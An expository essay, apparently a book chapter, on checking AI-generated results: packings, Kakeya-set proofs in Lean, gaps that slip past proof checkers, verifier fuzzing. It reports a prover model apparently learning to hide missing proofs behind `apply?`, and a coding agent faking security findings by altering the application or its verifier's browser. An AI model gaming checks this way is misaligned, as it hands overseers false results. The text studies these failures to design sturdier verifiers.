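The packings are almost certainly valid, but Sander also presents them as evidence that a language model can cheaply evolve better algorithms. His own table shows that the starting program beat all ten records before the model changed anything. The model's rewrites raised the total across all twelve problem sizes by only about 1%. The results are still discoveries for someone who wants good packings. The right way to check what the model contributed is to compare them with the starting program's results, since checking the circles more strictly would not help.

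Physical replication tests the result itself instead of a model of it, so a trial on a test rig would have exposed Feldt's first brake controllers at once. Trials have to vary the conditions, because Thompson's circuit would have passed any number of repeat trials on its original chip in the same laboratory. Testing it on a second chip in a colder room would have been a much better check. Physical trials are also expensive, so there are usually few of them, and ten successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about a quarter.

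### Formal proof and the Kakeya sets

No number of tests can establish a mathematical claim about infinitely many cases, so the strongest check is a proof. Georgiev and colleagues combined AlphaEvolve with two other Google DeepMind systems to get one.

The problem is to build a Kakeya set over a finite field with as few points as possible. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction. The field consists of the numbers from 0 to *m* − 1, where *m* is a prime, and arithmetic wraps around at *m*, as hours do on a clock. A point in three dimensions has three of these numbers as coordinates, so there are *m*³ points.

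AlphaEvolve wrote programs that construct such sets, and the evaluator scored each program by the average size of its sets across many large primes. A construction could do well on those primes but fail on others. When one looked promising, the researchers asked Deep Think, a reasoning system, for a proof and an exact formula for the size of the set. They then compared the formula with the sizes they had recorded for several primes. Finally, they used AlphaProof to translate the proof into Lean, where a computer could verify every step.

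In three dimensions, this worked. One construction gives sets of at most

*m*³/4 + 7*m*²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This slightly improves on the best earlier bound. For *m* = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, and counting the points in AlphaEvolve's set also gives 53. Agreement like this is evidence for the formula, but only the proof covers all the primes that nobody tried.

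Neither check worked in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a more advanced part of number theory, and was too difficult for AlphaProof. Lean's mathematical library has to contain the results that a proof relies on, so the method works best on long but fairly elementary arguments. The researchers could not compare sizes either, because the formula included an error term bounded only by an unspecified multiple of *m*^1.5, and any finite list of sizes is compatible with such a formula. They had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

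The more interesting result therefore took more work to check, and the check was less certain. This is probably common, since a result that goes well beyond existing knowledge is also likely to go beyond the library that an automatic checker depends on. A team that estimates verification effort from past checks may find that its best results take far more work to verify.

### What a proof assistant confirms

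A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks formal proofs. Its central part, the kernel, confirms that an encoded statement follows from the permitted axioms and definitions. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this from semantic review, in which someone checks whether the encoded statement means the same thing as the original problem.

The kernel cannot do the second job because it has only the encoded statement and nothing to compare it with. If someone accidentally defined a line so that a single point counted as one, tiny sets would qualify as Kakeya sets, and a proof that they did would be valid. Even a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean, where subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0.

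A formal proof can therefore still correctly answer a misread question, as many of Aletheia's answers did. Jiang and colleagues mention FormalAlign, a model trained to score how well a formal statement matches its informal source. They note that such a score may reduce the work of reviewing but does not establish that the two mean the same thing. A person who knows the subject should read the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

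The software around the kernel can also be at fault. In Lean, the proof-writing command (or "tactic") `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that might help with the current step. According to *LeanTree* (2025), leaving it in a finished proof is equivalent to writing `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally warns about such a gap, but versions before 4.20.0 had a bug that could suppress the warning.

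*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found at least three invalid proofs of this kind among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs. One was for a problem in the miniF2F benchmark and two were for problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a university mathematics competition. Both Putnam proofs came from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model. *LeanTree* suggests that this version may have learned to exploit the tactic during reinforcement learning, which would help explain why it beat the 671-billion-parameter version on some problems about the sizes of sets.

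Searching for the word `sorry` does not find these gaps. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another proof by the smaller model that compiled and passed such a search. It had the usual outline of a proof by induction, but the key step tried several tactics and then fell back on `apply?`. The gap showed up in the list of axioms the proof depended on, which included the one Lean uses for missing proofs.

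*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using a repaired version of Lean and inspecting the axioms behind every proof. It also describes comparator, a stricter checker that permits only a conservative set of axioms. Comparator rejects proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, because bugs in compiled code have led to proofs of false statements. These precautions take little effort, so a team should apply them to every proof before it pays a mathematician to read the statement.

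### When the optimizer exploits the check

A new check gives the optimizer another thing to exploit. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters when a coding agent looks for cross-site scripting flaws in web applications. These flaws let an attacker use a website to run code in another user's browser.

Lyu and colleagues ran Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, on 27 applications with five versions of the verifier, adding one safeguard each time. The agent had access to each application's source code and server. Precision is the share of accepted reports that describe real flaws.

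| Verifier | Accepted reports | Real flaws | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Adds a browser that detects whether the code runs | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| Adds a fresh copy of the application for each check | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| Adds limits on what a submitted attack can do | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Adds separate attacker and victim accounts | 14 | 14 | 100% |

When the agent judged its own work, it often saw its code in a page's text and wrongly concluded that the code had run. Checking in a real browser rules out that mistake, but precision fell from 45% to 9% because the agent had found another way to pass. It could change the application's database or files directly, so that the browser ran the code even though the application had no flaw. With this check alone, an accepted report had a *p* of 0.91.

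The number of real flaws found doubled at the same step, so the browser check was not simply worse. Lyu and colleagues explain that the agent had often stopped early because it wrongly believed it had succeeded. With a stricter test, it searched longer and found both more real flaws and more ways to cheat.

The next safeguard discarded the agent's changes to the application and replayed each attack on a clean copy. Some agents' attacks still worked by inserting code directly into the browser that the verifier was watching. The limits on submitted attacks prevented this, since the attacker's side could only send network requests and the victim's side could only perform ordinary actions such as clicking and scrolling. The remaining false reports involved the wrong people, such as an administrator "attacking" a site through a feature that lets administrators add code. Using separate accounts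 whose passwords the agent had never seen eliminated these reports.

This design removes the means of cheating instead of trying to detect it afterwards. The same approach would suit many optimizers. The team can run the check on a clean machine, pass it only the candidate, and allow the candidate only the actions available in real use.

The perfect score in the last row comes from 14 reports, so the true share of exploits among accepted reports could be as high as about 20%. On a larger set of 50 applications, all 30 accepted reports were real, which lowers that limit to about 10%. Lyu and colleagues tested only one agent and one model, and they added the safeguards in a single order, so the table does not show how well each works alone. Their verifier could also accept a false report if someone assigned the roles wrongly, for instance by giving the attacker's role to a person trusted to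 add code to the application.

The false-alarm rate is harder to judge. On 45 other applications with known flaws, the agent found the known flaw in 36% of cases. Some failures occurred because the agent never noticed the flaw, and others because it could not build an attack that the verifier would accept. Lyu and colleagues do not say how many real flaws fell into the second group.

### Measuring a check's error rates

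The two thresholds depend on *h* and *a*, and a team can estimate *h* and *a* before it uses a check. Ray does this by fuzzing verifiers, which means testing them on large numbers of generated inputs, as programmers do with software. His program takes tasks with known answers, generates right and wrong responses of many types, and counts how often the verifier misjudges them. The experiments ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

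Ray first tested verifiers with deliberate bugs. A mathematics verifier that took the first number anywhere in a response as the answer missed 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the miss rate to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, but comparing numbers more strictly brought the rate to zero. Measuring the miss rate after each repair shows which repairs are worth making.

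He then tested existing open-source verifiers. One of them, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses and all 40 correct ones. If we take these proportions as the true rates, *h* is 0.83 and *a* is 1. If the check cost 5 in the running example, it would be worth running when *p* is between about 0.03 and 0.54.

All ten misses were responses that contained the correct number but never marked it as the final answer. Math-verify accepted every response of this type. Ray describes this as a mismatch with his own stricter rules, and a team with looser rules might not count it as an error. If it is an error, the average miss rate of 17% is misleading, because a search that adapts to the check will concentrate on this type and *h* will fall towards zero. In Ray's experiments with the buggy verifiers, a single round of altering the responses they had wrongly accepted produced a set in which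 they wrongly accepted every response.

The team should therefore record the miss rate for each type of wrong response and repair the worst gaps before relying on the average. The team also needs correct responses in unusual forms, such as fractions and percentages, to measure false alarms. The responses that Ray generated for tool requests and code were all wrong, so he could not use them to measure *a*. His only evidence about false alarms for code comes from the 4 correct programs in his separate test of 20.

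A verifier can also have a low miss rate because it cannot interpret its input. In Ray's test, another open-source tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong responses but could not interpret any of them. A third verifier, based on the algebra software SymPy, accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the 60 wrong ones. However, it could interpret only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats that the test did not include.
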